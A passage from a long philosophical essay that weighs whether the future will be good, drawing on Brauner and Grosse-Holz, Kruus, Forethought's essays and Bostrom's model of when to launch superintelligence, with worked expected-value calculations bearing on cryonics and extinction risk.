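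Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a similar reason for optimism in 2013. He thought how good a world is depends mostly on how much effort people put into making it good, even if that is a small part of what they do. He also expected altruists to gain influence over time. One objection is that natural selection may have favoured people in the past who helped others without calculating the benefit to themselves, so genuine altruism might disappear among far-sighted people, who can calculate it. Christiano replied that far-sighted altruists will also gather resources, survive and cooperate, because these all help them do good later. Selection would then favour patience over selfishness, and patient people may be more altruistic than average.

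Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepted the logic but doubted that very patient altruists would outcompete corporations and governments with medium-term goals. In a remark that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he wrote that "Human(e) values have only a mild degree of control in the present." Patient people also aren't necessarily kind, since a dictator who expected to live for ten thousand years would have every reason to plan ahead.

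The strongest objections concern futures in which the people in charge are indifferent to the welfare of other minds. Factory farms make chickens suffer, though nobody built them out of hatred for chickens. Future people might run vast numbers of digital minds as workers, as test subjects or for entertainment, and if those minds can suffer, their welfare could matter more than that of the people in charge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that such minds would be as likely to have good lives as bad ones even if nobody cared about them. They point out that there were evolutionary reasons for pain to be more intense than pleasure, because a single injury can end an animal's chance to reproduce and a single meal can't do nearly as much good, but that designers of digital minds wouldn't be under that pressure.

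That is a fair reason not to assume digital minds would suffer as wild animals do, but the history of farming is evidence against assuming an average of zero. Farmers bred chickens for fast growth, and many now live in pain because their joints can't carry their weight. People who design minds for performance may make similar trade-offs. In the invented example, if the average indifferent future were worth −15 instead of −5, the expected value would fall to about −4.4.

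Critics of the optimistic view also think deliberate harm is more common than its supporters assume. Future people might create suffering for revenge, for punishment, for sport, or as a threat against rivals who care about the victims. One critic scored the main arguments on both sides and combined these or other people's scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, slightly negative 40% and slightly positive 30%. The scores were subjective, and the critic warned readers not to rely on them much.

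### How much weight suffering gets

On a suffering-focused view, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Moderate versions give suffering extra weight. In the invented example, the total is negative for anyone who weighs suffering more than about 1.8 times as heavily as happiness. Such a weighting is not unusual. MacAskill, who is optimistic about the future, estimates in draft work that a person unsure which moral theory is right should give bads like suffering four to ten times the weight of goods. He still suspects that capturing more of the good is a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects bads to be rarer than missed opportunities to create goods.

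Stronger versions hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On these views, a future that contains any torture is worse than an empty universe, however many people flourish in it. The break-even probability of a bad future therefore falls to zero. Since a large future is unlikely to be free of extreme suffering, forecasts of how much happiness it will contain no longer affect whether it is better than an empty universe.

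The best argument for the stronger versions is a case philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which compares two worlds. The first is full of very happy people and has no suffering. The second has an even larger population in constant agony, plus an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If happiness and suffering simply add up, the second world is better as long as the last group is large enough. Many people can't accept this. Giving suffering ten times the weight doesn't avoid the conclusion, because the second world would again be better if the last group were ten times larger.

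The stronger versions also imply a sharp cutoff between pains that happiness can outweigh and pains that it never can. Because pains range from mild to extreme in tiny steps, two nearly identical pains must fall on opposite sides of that cutoff. A timid person has much the same difficulty with the devil's offers, where one swap has to be the last worth taking.

Each side suspects the other of bias. Optimists may overrate life because evolution would have weeded out creatures that thought it wasn't worth the suffering, and because people dislike seeming ungrateful for being alive. Pessimists may give too little weight to a trillion happy lives, which nobody can picture, when they compare them with one vivid case of torture. I don't see how to decide which bias is larger, and identifying them doesn't show how much weight suffering should get relative to happiness.

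Caution can have the same effect as a suffering-focused view. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Buchak's does, sometimes favour bringing extinction forward, even for someone who counts happiness and suffering equally.

Few people who doubt the value of the future conclude that we should try to raise the risk of extinction. Suffering-focused critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue strongly against doing so. They say such attempts would betray people with other values, could cause catastrophes that leave survivors in a crueller world, and would risk everything on a disputed moral theory. They recommend working to make the future better if humanity survives.

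### Leaving the decision to later generations

A common reply to this uncertainty is to keep humanity going and let wiser descendants decide. If they find that settling space would do more harm than good, they can stay on Earth, whereas extinction would permanently remove the choice. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is real but small, and illustrate it with a table of made-up values for space settlement. The rows show which moral view a person would hold after reflection, and the columns show who will control the future.

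| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. If later generations could stop settling space, good people whose values turned out to be suffering-focused would do so, which would change the −10 to 0 and raise the average to −1.25. Indifferent people would carry on. If they also stopped whenever settlement was harmful, the average would be 25. The option to stop is therefore worth 2.5 on these figures, out of a possible 28.75, because the people who would use it well are mostly people who would have settled space fairly well anyway.

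In the fuller model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds 0.07. Even good people would have to understand the consequences, care enough to give up large profits, and coordinate so well that no single group left on its own. They would also have to decide in time, since nobody could call back self-copying probes already on their way to other stars.

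Ettinger's advice that unhappy revived people could simply end their lives has the same weakness.

### What happens if humans die out

If humans go extinct, another species might evolve a technological civilisation on Earth, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have used. A pessimist about humans therefore needs to compare them with these possible successors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humans to be preferable, because human values are probably closer than alien ones to what people today would endorse on reflection.

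For a pessimist who thinks human settlement would be bad, the possibility that aliens would settle the same space instead reverses the conclusion only if they are likely enough to do so and would do enough harm. If the chance is one in four, they would have to do more than four times as much harm as humans. They would probably also start millions of years later and reach fewer galaxies, so they would have to do even more harm in each galaxy they settled. There is no data on how kind or harmful aliens would be.

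Extinction caused by AI differs from other kinds because the AI would probably settle space itself. People with almost any moral view would prefer a future shaped by human values to one shaped by an AI's arbitrary goals, so pessimists have more reason to prevent extinction by AI than other kinds of extinction. Some suffering-focused critics are less sure, and think such an AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

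Humans might also find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this could outweigh the suffering that space settlement creates. They assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on goals that today's people would approve of as on opposite goals. Their critics think the highest ratio anyone could justify is 10 to 1, and at that ratio the same estimate shows settlement creating more suffering than humans would relieve.

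Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion therefore rests partly on the side effects of trying to prevent extinction. Work on pandemics and nuclear war also prevents smaller disasters, which are far more likely than extinction and could leave the survivors with worse values and less cooperation. They roughly estimate that this benefit is about half as large as that of avoiding extinction itself. Pessimists can accept this part of their case most easily, but it supports peace and disaster prevention and gives little evidence about whether the future will be good.

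### Axiological cluelessness

Perhaps nobody can know anything useful about the value of the distant future. Kruus's *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) sets out two versions of this idea. On the strong version, people are completely ignorant of whether the world will be good or bad thousands or millions of years from now. On the weak version, they know something, but so little that they should allow for their ignorance when making decisions.

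Kruus cites the poor record of long-range forecasts as evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent twenty years scoring experts' political and economic predictions, and found that accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Some demographers think population forecasts shouldn't go beyond 30 years. Kruus also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends heavily on new knowledge, which nobody can predict in detail because anyone who could would already have it.

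Under the strong version, Kruus applies the principle of indifference and gives good and bad futures a 50% chance each. Their values cancel out, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero, and the only value in preventing extinction is saving the people who would otherwise die.

Kruus tests how this affects estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion on stronger health systems worldwide to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. They counted 10¹⁶ future life-years as lost in an extinction, and produced six estimates of the cost of saving one. Five of the six were below $100, roughly what it costs to save a year of life through the best global health charities. Under strong cluelessness, only people alive today count, with about 50 years each, or 400 billion life-years. Only one of the six estimates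 then matches the charities.

Under the weak version, however, if the chance that the future is good rises from 50% to 50.1%, *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that preventing extinction is again the better use of money on four of the six estimates. If the future is either wholly good or wholly bad, a 50.1% chance of good and a 49.9% chance of bad leave a net 0.2%. That share of 10¹⁶ life-years is 20 trillion, or 50 times the life-years of everyone alive.

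Kruus takes this to suggest that the case for preventing extinction is quite robust, as long as the future population is very large. But at 49.9%, the future subtracts 20 trillion life-years, 50 times as many as saving everyone alive adds, so preventing extinction looks very harmful. The break-even point is about 49.998%. Nobody can tell 50.1% from 49.9% on a question like this, so a person who takes the sum literally can't tell whether preventing extinction is good or bad. With a smaller future population, the numbers are less extreme, and the lives of people alive today count for more.

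The strong version is overstated, however. Kruus justifies equal chances by arguing that every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopia as its mirror image. The argument from motives contradicts this, because a world where people use their wealth to make themselves miserable is harder to believe in than one where they use it to make themselves happy, even a million years ahead. Kruus replies in general terms that principles of human behaviour may stop holding. But even some chance that such a principle still holds is a reason to put the probability of a good future above 50%. There are also reasons to put it lower, such as indifference towards digital minds.

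### How narrow the target is

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how good the future will be compared with how good it could be. On their scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is worth 1. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill gives an example with an 80% chance of survival and an average value of 0.1 if humanity survives. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% × 0.1, or 0.02, to the expected value. Raising the value of every surviving future to 1 would add 80% × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill concedes that raising the value may be much harder than guaranteeing survival.

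Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that an average as low as 0.1 is plausible. A world in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives around one star, with almost no suffering, could still be far from the best possible. It might be tiny compared with what was possible, or its people might have settled on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well, or they might treat digital minds as property. Any of this could be true without anyone there noticing.

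Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 that an exceptionally good future scores.

This model has the same weakness as Harris's thirteen conditions for cryonics, since the factors may not be independent. A society that is wise about digital minds is probably also wise about wellbeing. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be one sixth, more than five times as high as it is when they are independent. The model also can't produce a negative number, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction. If one factor could be negative, for example because the average digital mind suffers,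 a larger civilisation would make the total lower.

The essay also argues that very few moral views make a near-best future easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves a twenty-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has an upper limit, a modest utopia could come close to it. But if goods and bads each have their own limit, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars can lose more than half its value because one part in 10²² has gone wrong. Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit avoids this problem, but then a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would have no value. Adding one happy solar system would make that future a near-utopia.

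People could still reach a small target by aiming at it, as engineers did with powered flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that most people would aim at the same target. Today's agreement is largely about health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty of these, people who care about pleasure and people who care about achievement will want different worlds. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous, either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

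Trade gives more reason for hope, according to the essay. If most people want a comfortable utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with happy minds, the majority can take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both get nearly everything they want. Partly because of arguments like this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the value of the future, given survival, from under 1% of the best feasible future to 5–10%.

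So the essays make a rather hopeful forecast but give the expected future a disappointing score. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to question Moorhouse in April. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse granted that the scale has a "missing mood", because a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sounds barren but might be wonderful to live in. Another reader asked why anyone should aim at such a small target and probably miss, instead of making more reachable futures more pleasant and secure. That is a good question for people who doubt they can steer the future. MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that keeps many possibilities open and makes its big decisions carefully, which would suit both approaches.

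A follow-up, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if nearly all futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. If many futures fall in between, improving them can matter as much as ensuring there is a future at all.

### Facts, moral weights and the badness of suffering

Two people who disagree about whether the future will be good may differ only about the facts, about whose welfare counts, or about how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. In the example with a 10% chance of caring people in control, the expected value was about 4.6. If that chance is only 5%, and the chance of indifferent people in control is 5 percentage points higher, the expected value falls to −0.7. If both people accept the original forecast but one gives suffering twice the weight, that person gets −0.9. Evidence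 about future people's motives could change the first of these results, but it would do little to change a person's reasons for giving suffering more weight.

The question of whose welfare counts is partly factual and partly moral. Whether an insect or a computer program feels anything is a factual question, although nobody knows how to settle it. How much a faint feeling in a tiny brain should count is a moral question, so people who agreed on every fact about insects could still weigh insects' feelings differently and reach opposite conclusions about the future.

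Extrapolation works best for beings who resemble those in the historical record, which includes no digital minds. It gives some support to expecting that people with a voice in their society will live better as it gets richer, at least over the next few decades. It gives much less support to claims about those who can't protest, since the gains of the last century went mainly to groups that could organise, strike and vote.

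Reasoning about motives applies further into the future because it doesn't depend on any particular trend continuing. It supports the claims that people will rarely set out to create suffering on a vast scale and that those who hold power will usually live well. It can't show that the future will be good on balance, since that depends on what happens to everyone the powerful don't care about.

This makes the case for optimism less reassuring for a cryonics buyer. A person who wakes after three centuries with no money, useful skills or living friends isn't one of the people whose preferences shape the future. Their position is closer to that of the digital minds, and how well they live will depend on whether the people in charge care about someone with nothing to offer.

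## A model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for the people alive today, counting only how long they live and how good those years are. He leaves out the trillions of people who might one day live, on whom calculations about the long-term future usually depend. On this person-affecting view, extinction is bad only for the people it kills.

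Launching superintelligence resembles buying cryonics in that both risk something people have now for a very long life in a society they can't describe. But a cryonics buyer risks mainly a fee, while a launch would risk everyone's remaining years, including those of people who never agreed to it.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it they face a small risk every day that will almost certainly kill them within months or years. Opponents of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette instead, in which the player would be perfectly safe if they put the gun down. The surgery comparison is fair in that people aren't safe without a launch either. About 170,000 die each day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. The comparison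 is weaker on who takes the risk, because a failed operation kills only a patient who agreed to it, while a failed launch could kill people who never agreed.

### The 97% threshold

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could give everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the risk that a launch immediately kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

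(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The general version needs four quantities:

- m0, the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%)
- m1, the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400)
- q0, a quality weight for a year of life now
- q1, a quality weight for a year of life after a successful launch

At a constant death rate m, the average remaining life is 1/m years. A person's remaining life is therefore worth q0/m0 without a launch and q1/m1 after a successful one. Launching raises the expected total if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which rearranges to

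x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

If years after the launch are twice as good as years now, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and doesn't improve its quality, the threshold falls to 33%. The 97% threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. When a reader complained that the 1,400 figure was arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was, and said he had picked it to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk.

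### Waiting for safer AI

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but 2.5% of people die each year and miss the long life that a successful launch would bring. In Bostrom's basic timing model, these effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). Above that level it is better to wait, and below it, to launch. The table shows the level for several rates of progress, and how long the wait would be from different starting risks.

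| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years instead of 31 for the top right-hand entry. A reader who reran the model found the error, and the formula confirms it.)

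Waits are short when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. They are usually also short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The remaining risks at launch, shown in the second column, are more alarming than the waits. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

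In the basic model, the launch level stays the same while the risk falls, so each year of waiting shortens the remaining wait by a year. The reader who found the error above also mistakenly thought that people who ran this model again a year later would get the same wait as before, and so might wait forever.

Discounting later years changes the results much more than Bostrom's summary suggests. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33. The threshold for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to 44%, or to 72% if years after the launch are twice as good. Discounting usually favours waiting, because it reduces the value of later centuries. But if life after the launch would be much better than now, it favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better years to start soon.

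Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects many of them. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, on which doubling the years multiplies their value by about 1.7. In the simple model, the curve lowers the 97% only to about 93%. In the timing model, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, safety improves by 10% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and years after the launch are twice as good as those before.

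In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time until superintelligence is ready from any pause before people deploy it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help with their work. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on safety research speeding up at that stage, for which he has an argument but no data. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is also better than fixing a launch date in advance.

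The best date also differs between people. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not survive a delay, while healthy young people can wait longer. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would make the best date earlier, since poor people also tend to die sooner.

### Adding a future worse than death

Bostrom assumes that both quality weights are positive, so the worst possible result of a launch is death. He notes that the best time to launch is then about the same whether life afterwards becomes 1,000 or 10,000 times better than it is now or improves more modestly. The timing would change completely if q1, the weight for life after a launch, were negative, because that life would then be worse than death.

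The extension below is not Bostrom's. Let s be the chance that a launch leads to a lasting future worse than death, and suppose such a future is k times as bad as the good one is good. If k is 10, for example, people might live for 1,400 years, each ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, or for 14,000 years that are each only as bad as an ordinary year is good. With quality weights of 1 for ordinary and good years, launching raises the expected total if

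(1 − x − s) × 1,400 − s × k × 1,400 > 40

which gives

s < (1 − x − 40/1,400)/(1 + k)

At a 10% risk of universal death, the limits are:

| How bad the bad future is | Launching raises the total if s is below |
|---|---|
| As bad as the good one is good | 44% |
| Ten times as bad | 8% |
| A hundred times as bad | 0.9% |

The middle limit of 8% is close to the cryonics buyer's break-even probability of 9% because the two formulas have the same structure. The 40 years of ordinary life take the place of the fee, and surviving the launch takes the place of revival. A 3% discount rate lowers the limit to about 3%.

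Futures without superintelligence could also be terrible, but this affects the comparison much less. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people's remaining 40 years will be ten times as bad as ordinary years are good. The expected value of not launching falls from 40 years to 18, which raises the 8% limit by less than 0.2 percentage points. A terrible future with superintelligence matters much more because the technology that makes a good life 35 times longer could also lengthen a bad one by as much.

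Bostrom's paper comes closest to this subject where it discusses misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with what people want. In the notes, he defines the risk x as the probability that AI causes human extinction, or more generally as the expected share of people who die. He says the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction, "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone.

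That follows only if the survivors have good lives. Suppose a launch is certain to produce a misaligned AI, which has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If people in the remaining 10% of cases live for 1,400 good years, the average is 140 good years, and launching looks worthwhile. But if half of those cases are as bad as the other half are good, the average is zero.

Bostrom mentions lasting political oppression as a danger of trying to stop AI. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism, and a pause with a military exemption might make a coup easier. These worries are reasonable, but a small group that controlled a superintelligence would have at least as much power over everyone else. A fair comparison should therefore count lasting oppression as a risk of launching superintelligence as well as of pausing.

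Binder's earlier paper on artificial general intelligence, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), has a similar gap, since it ignores the possibility that some successful outcomes are much better than others. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk of extinction. Fear of a future worse than death would give selfish actors a reason to be more careful.

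### How likely such futures are

On LessWrong, a forum for debates about AI and rationality, the commenter cousin_it objected that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* left out outcomes worse than universal death. The main example was inescapable servitude, in which powerful people align AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever. cousin_it thought such outcomes were typical of many near-misses at alignment, but gave no probability.

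Another commenter replied that servitude makes no economic sense once machines do everything better than humans, much as niplav argues about enslaved emulations. cousin_it answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, and that history has many ugly examples. This motive would remain after full automation. But a ruler who wanted servants might need only a few thousand, so most people's chance of becoming one could be small, as with the museum that wants ten specimens. The danger to an average person is much greater if rulers want to dominate everybody, or if they neglect people who have no power to protest.

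Some readers thought Bostrom had left these futures out deliberately, as one of the "arcane" subjects he sets aside, along with simulations, aliens and the moral status of digital minds. One reader replied that fates worse than death occur every day, and that any technology able to cure all disease could also keep people alive in misery. That seems right, and it makes it hard to dismiss 1,400 years of captivity as exotic while treating an equally long healthy life as an ordinary possibility.

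The extension also shows how safety research could backfire. Each percentage point of s counts as much as 1 + k points of x. If k is 10, meaning a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good, a technique that cuts the risk of universal death by ten points isn't worth using if it raises the chance of lasting misery by one. Techniques that make AI obey its owners could have this effect if they prevent extinction but leave cruel owners in charge. Research that makes AI care about everyone would reduce both risks.

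### What the model leaves out

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that the model leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance was correct or endorse it all things considered, but he thought it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

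Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more harshly, comparing the stance to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Habryka and Bostrom can both be right, since a government can care much more about living citizens than future ones and still regard the end of its country as a catastrophe. The model gives that loss no weight beyond the deaths of people already alive.

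Giving even a small weight to later generations makes the wait much longer. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The 10% is invented, but it is a fairly small sacrifice for anyone who cares about later generations at all.

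The same reader drew an uncomfortable comparison from Bostrom's note about the expected share of deaths. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants.

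Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to continue, even if the numbers are the same. That is a good reason to treat the two plans differently, but it relies on moral considerations that the model leaves out, and these could also count against launching.

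The mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent central in *Full speed ahead!* He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody launches superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. On LessWrong, Bostrom defended the surgery comparison by saying that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. But the launch would be a single operation on eight billion patients, and the model implies that they should disagree about the date.

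Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that the offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse would seem absurd to most people. He also accuses Bostrom of making reckless proposals while keeping a way to disown them, and dreads what policymakers might do with the paper. Bostrom says explicitly that the analysis supports no particular policy. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only on the view he has chosen to study, so Häggström's complaint about the presentation is partly justified.

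### Other ways to live longer

The model assumes that launching superintelligence is the main way to escape an ordinary death. The commenter quetzal_rainbow pointed out that replacing the risk of doom with the risk that cryonics fails gives a good argument for cryonics, which doesn't endanger anyone else. If everyone had a 5% chance of revival into another 1,400 years of good life, the expected benefit would be 70 years, which would raise life expectancy without a launch from 40 years to 110 and lower the 97% threshold to 92%. With a 50% chance of revival, the threshold would fall to 47%.

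Preservation would also reduce the harm of waiting, because people who died before the launch might still benefit from it. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in treatments for ageing would be a good reason to launch later. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods already work, but doubted that many people would use them. In the paper, he says it might make sense to wait 50 years if it became clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it could greatly change the answer.

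Unequal access could also weaken the case for launching. Another reader imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires received the long lives. The average for the whole population would then hardly rise above 40 years, and almost any risk of extinction would be too high.

### Risk estimates from 2026

The table shows how far the formula can settle whether to launch, using figures from two commenters in the LessWrong discussion. One called it clearly bad thinking to put the risk of AI ruin below 15%, and personally estimated it at far above 50%. The other said there were experts and strong arguments for everything from 1% to 99%. The table treats these figures as risks of universal death, though "ruin" may include other disasters, and uses 75% for "far above 50%". For each risk, it gives the highest chance of a lasting future worse than death at which launching now is still better than never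 launching.

| Risk of universal death | Bad future as bad as the good one is good | Ten times as bad | A hundred times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 41% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 11% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 99% | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

People who put the risk at 1%, 15% or 75% should all prefer launching now to never launching if they accept the 1,400 years, don't discount them, care only about people alive today, and see no chance of a future worse than death. Under the formula, only someone who puts the risk at 99% should refuse. Better evidence about whether the risk is 15% or 75% therefore wouldn't change anyone's choice between launching now and never launching.

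It would change their answer about when to launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, the person at 15% should launch at once, while the person at 75% should wait about 13 years. With a 3% discount rate, they would also disagree about whether to launch at all if nobody could make AI safer and life after a launch were no better than life now. The threshold in that case is 44%, so only the person at 15% should launch.

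If a bad future is possible, its severity can matter more than the risk of death. Raising the risk of universal death from 15% to 75% cuts the highest acceptable s by a factor of almost four, while making the bad future a hundred times as bad, rather than ten, cuts it by a factor of nine. Suppose two people agree that the risk of universal death is 15% and the chance of lasting misery is 2%. If one thinks such misery is ten times as bad as a good future is good, and the other thinks it is a hundred times as bad, the first should favour launching and the second should oppose it.

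## When people can reasonably disagree

Some cryonics supporters think the question is settled. According to "Normal Cryonics," a post on LessWrong, people who can afford children can afford to sign them up for cryonics, and those who don't are lousy parents. In May 2010, an intern at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, responded on the same forum with "Abnormal Cryonics." The intern didn't dispute that preservation might work, but objected that LessWrong members had begun to treat signing up as obviously correct, like continental drift, and to think less of anyone who declined.

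The writer gave several reasons why a thoughtful person might decline:

- People who expect superintelligence soon may think it will either kill everyone, including those in storage, or cure death before they need preserving.
- The money might do more good elsewhere, for instance in preventing disasters that would also kill the person's friends and family.
- Some people don't much mind whether they themselves exist in the far future, as long as people similar enough to them do. A few don't want to live that long at all.
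- If the universe is so large that it contains many near-copies of each person, nobody knows how much the survival of one copy should matter.

The first reason depends on the buyer's age. A healthy 20-year-old who expects superintelligence within ten years has little use for cryonics, but an 80-year-old with the same forecast might die before then and need it. *Optimism versus cryonics* similarly describes cryonics as the most pessimistic position open to people who hope to live forever, because the optimists expect someone to cure ageing before they die. So optimism about technology can be a reason to decline cryonics, even though optimism about how future people will behave is a reason to accept it.

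"Abnormal Cryonics" doesn't treat declining as obviously right either, and it calls most of the common technical objections simply wrong. Its most useful point is that people who call cryonics the right choice may mean two different things. They may mean that it is the best choice given their uncertainty, or that they would still endorse it after working out everything that follows from their evidence and values.

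The same distinction applies to a student with ten seconds left in an exam, whose best guess may be B even though a full calculation would give C. Similarly, a cryonics buyer who is half convinced that an upload would be them may be right to sign up today, even though more thought might convince them that the upload would be someone else. The writer mainly objected to confidence in the stronger claim, which is about full reflection.

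None of this justifies declining without thinking about the question. In a footnote, the writer said almost everyone does this and called it a serious failure, even if declining turns out to be correct. That is a little harsh, since nobody has time to investigate every long shot.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two people can disagree about cryonics because they have different probabilities, utilities, attitudes to risk, or uses for the money. Suppose one buyer expects a 10% chance of revival and thinks 5% of revivals lead to a bad future. To this buyer, a good future is worth 100 units, a bad one is worth −1,000, and the fee costs 1. The expected gain is 10% × (95% × 100 − 5% × 1,000) − 1, or 3.5 units, so the buyer accepts. In each row below, a second person agrees with the buyer on all but one input.

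| The second person's only difference | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability: 10% of revivals are bad | −2 | Decline |
| Utility: a bad future is worth −3,000 | −6.5 | Decline |
| Attitude to risk: bad outcomes get extra weight | −10.1 | Decline |
| Other uses: the fee would otherwise buy something worth 6 | −1.5 | Decline |

The result for attitude to risk uses a simple version of Buchak's theory. The person starts from the worst outcome, −1,001, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Avoiding the bad future is an improvement of 1,000 units with a 99.5% chance, so it adds 990. A good revival is a further improvement of 100 units with a 9.5% chance, so it adds only 0.9. Someone who didn't square the chances would get 3.5 again.

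All five people choose correctly given their own numbers, though strict followers of Savage would exclude the risk-averse person, whose rule breaks the sure-thing principle. Evidence about future societies could change the choice of the person who thinks 10% of revivals are bad. It would have much less effect on the person who values a bad future at −3,000, because that number describes how much they fear that future.

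People can spend a long time debating an input on which they already roughly agree. Bryan Caplan recalls on Econlib that his fellow economist Robin Hanson presented the case for cryonics as a version of the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we could communicate with. Hanson talked almost entirely about the relevant sciences and how fast they were progressing. But their real dispute was about whether an upload of Hanson would still be Hanson, which no amount of progress in those sciences would have settled.

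### Personal probabilities

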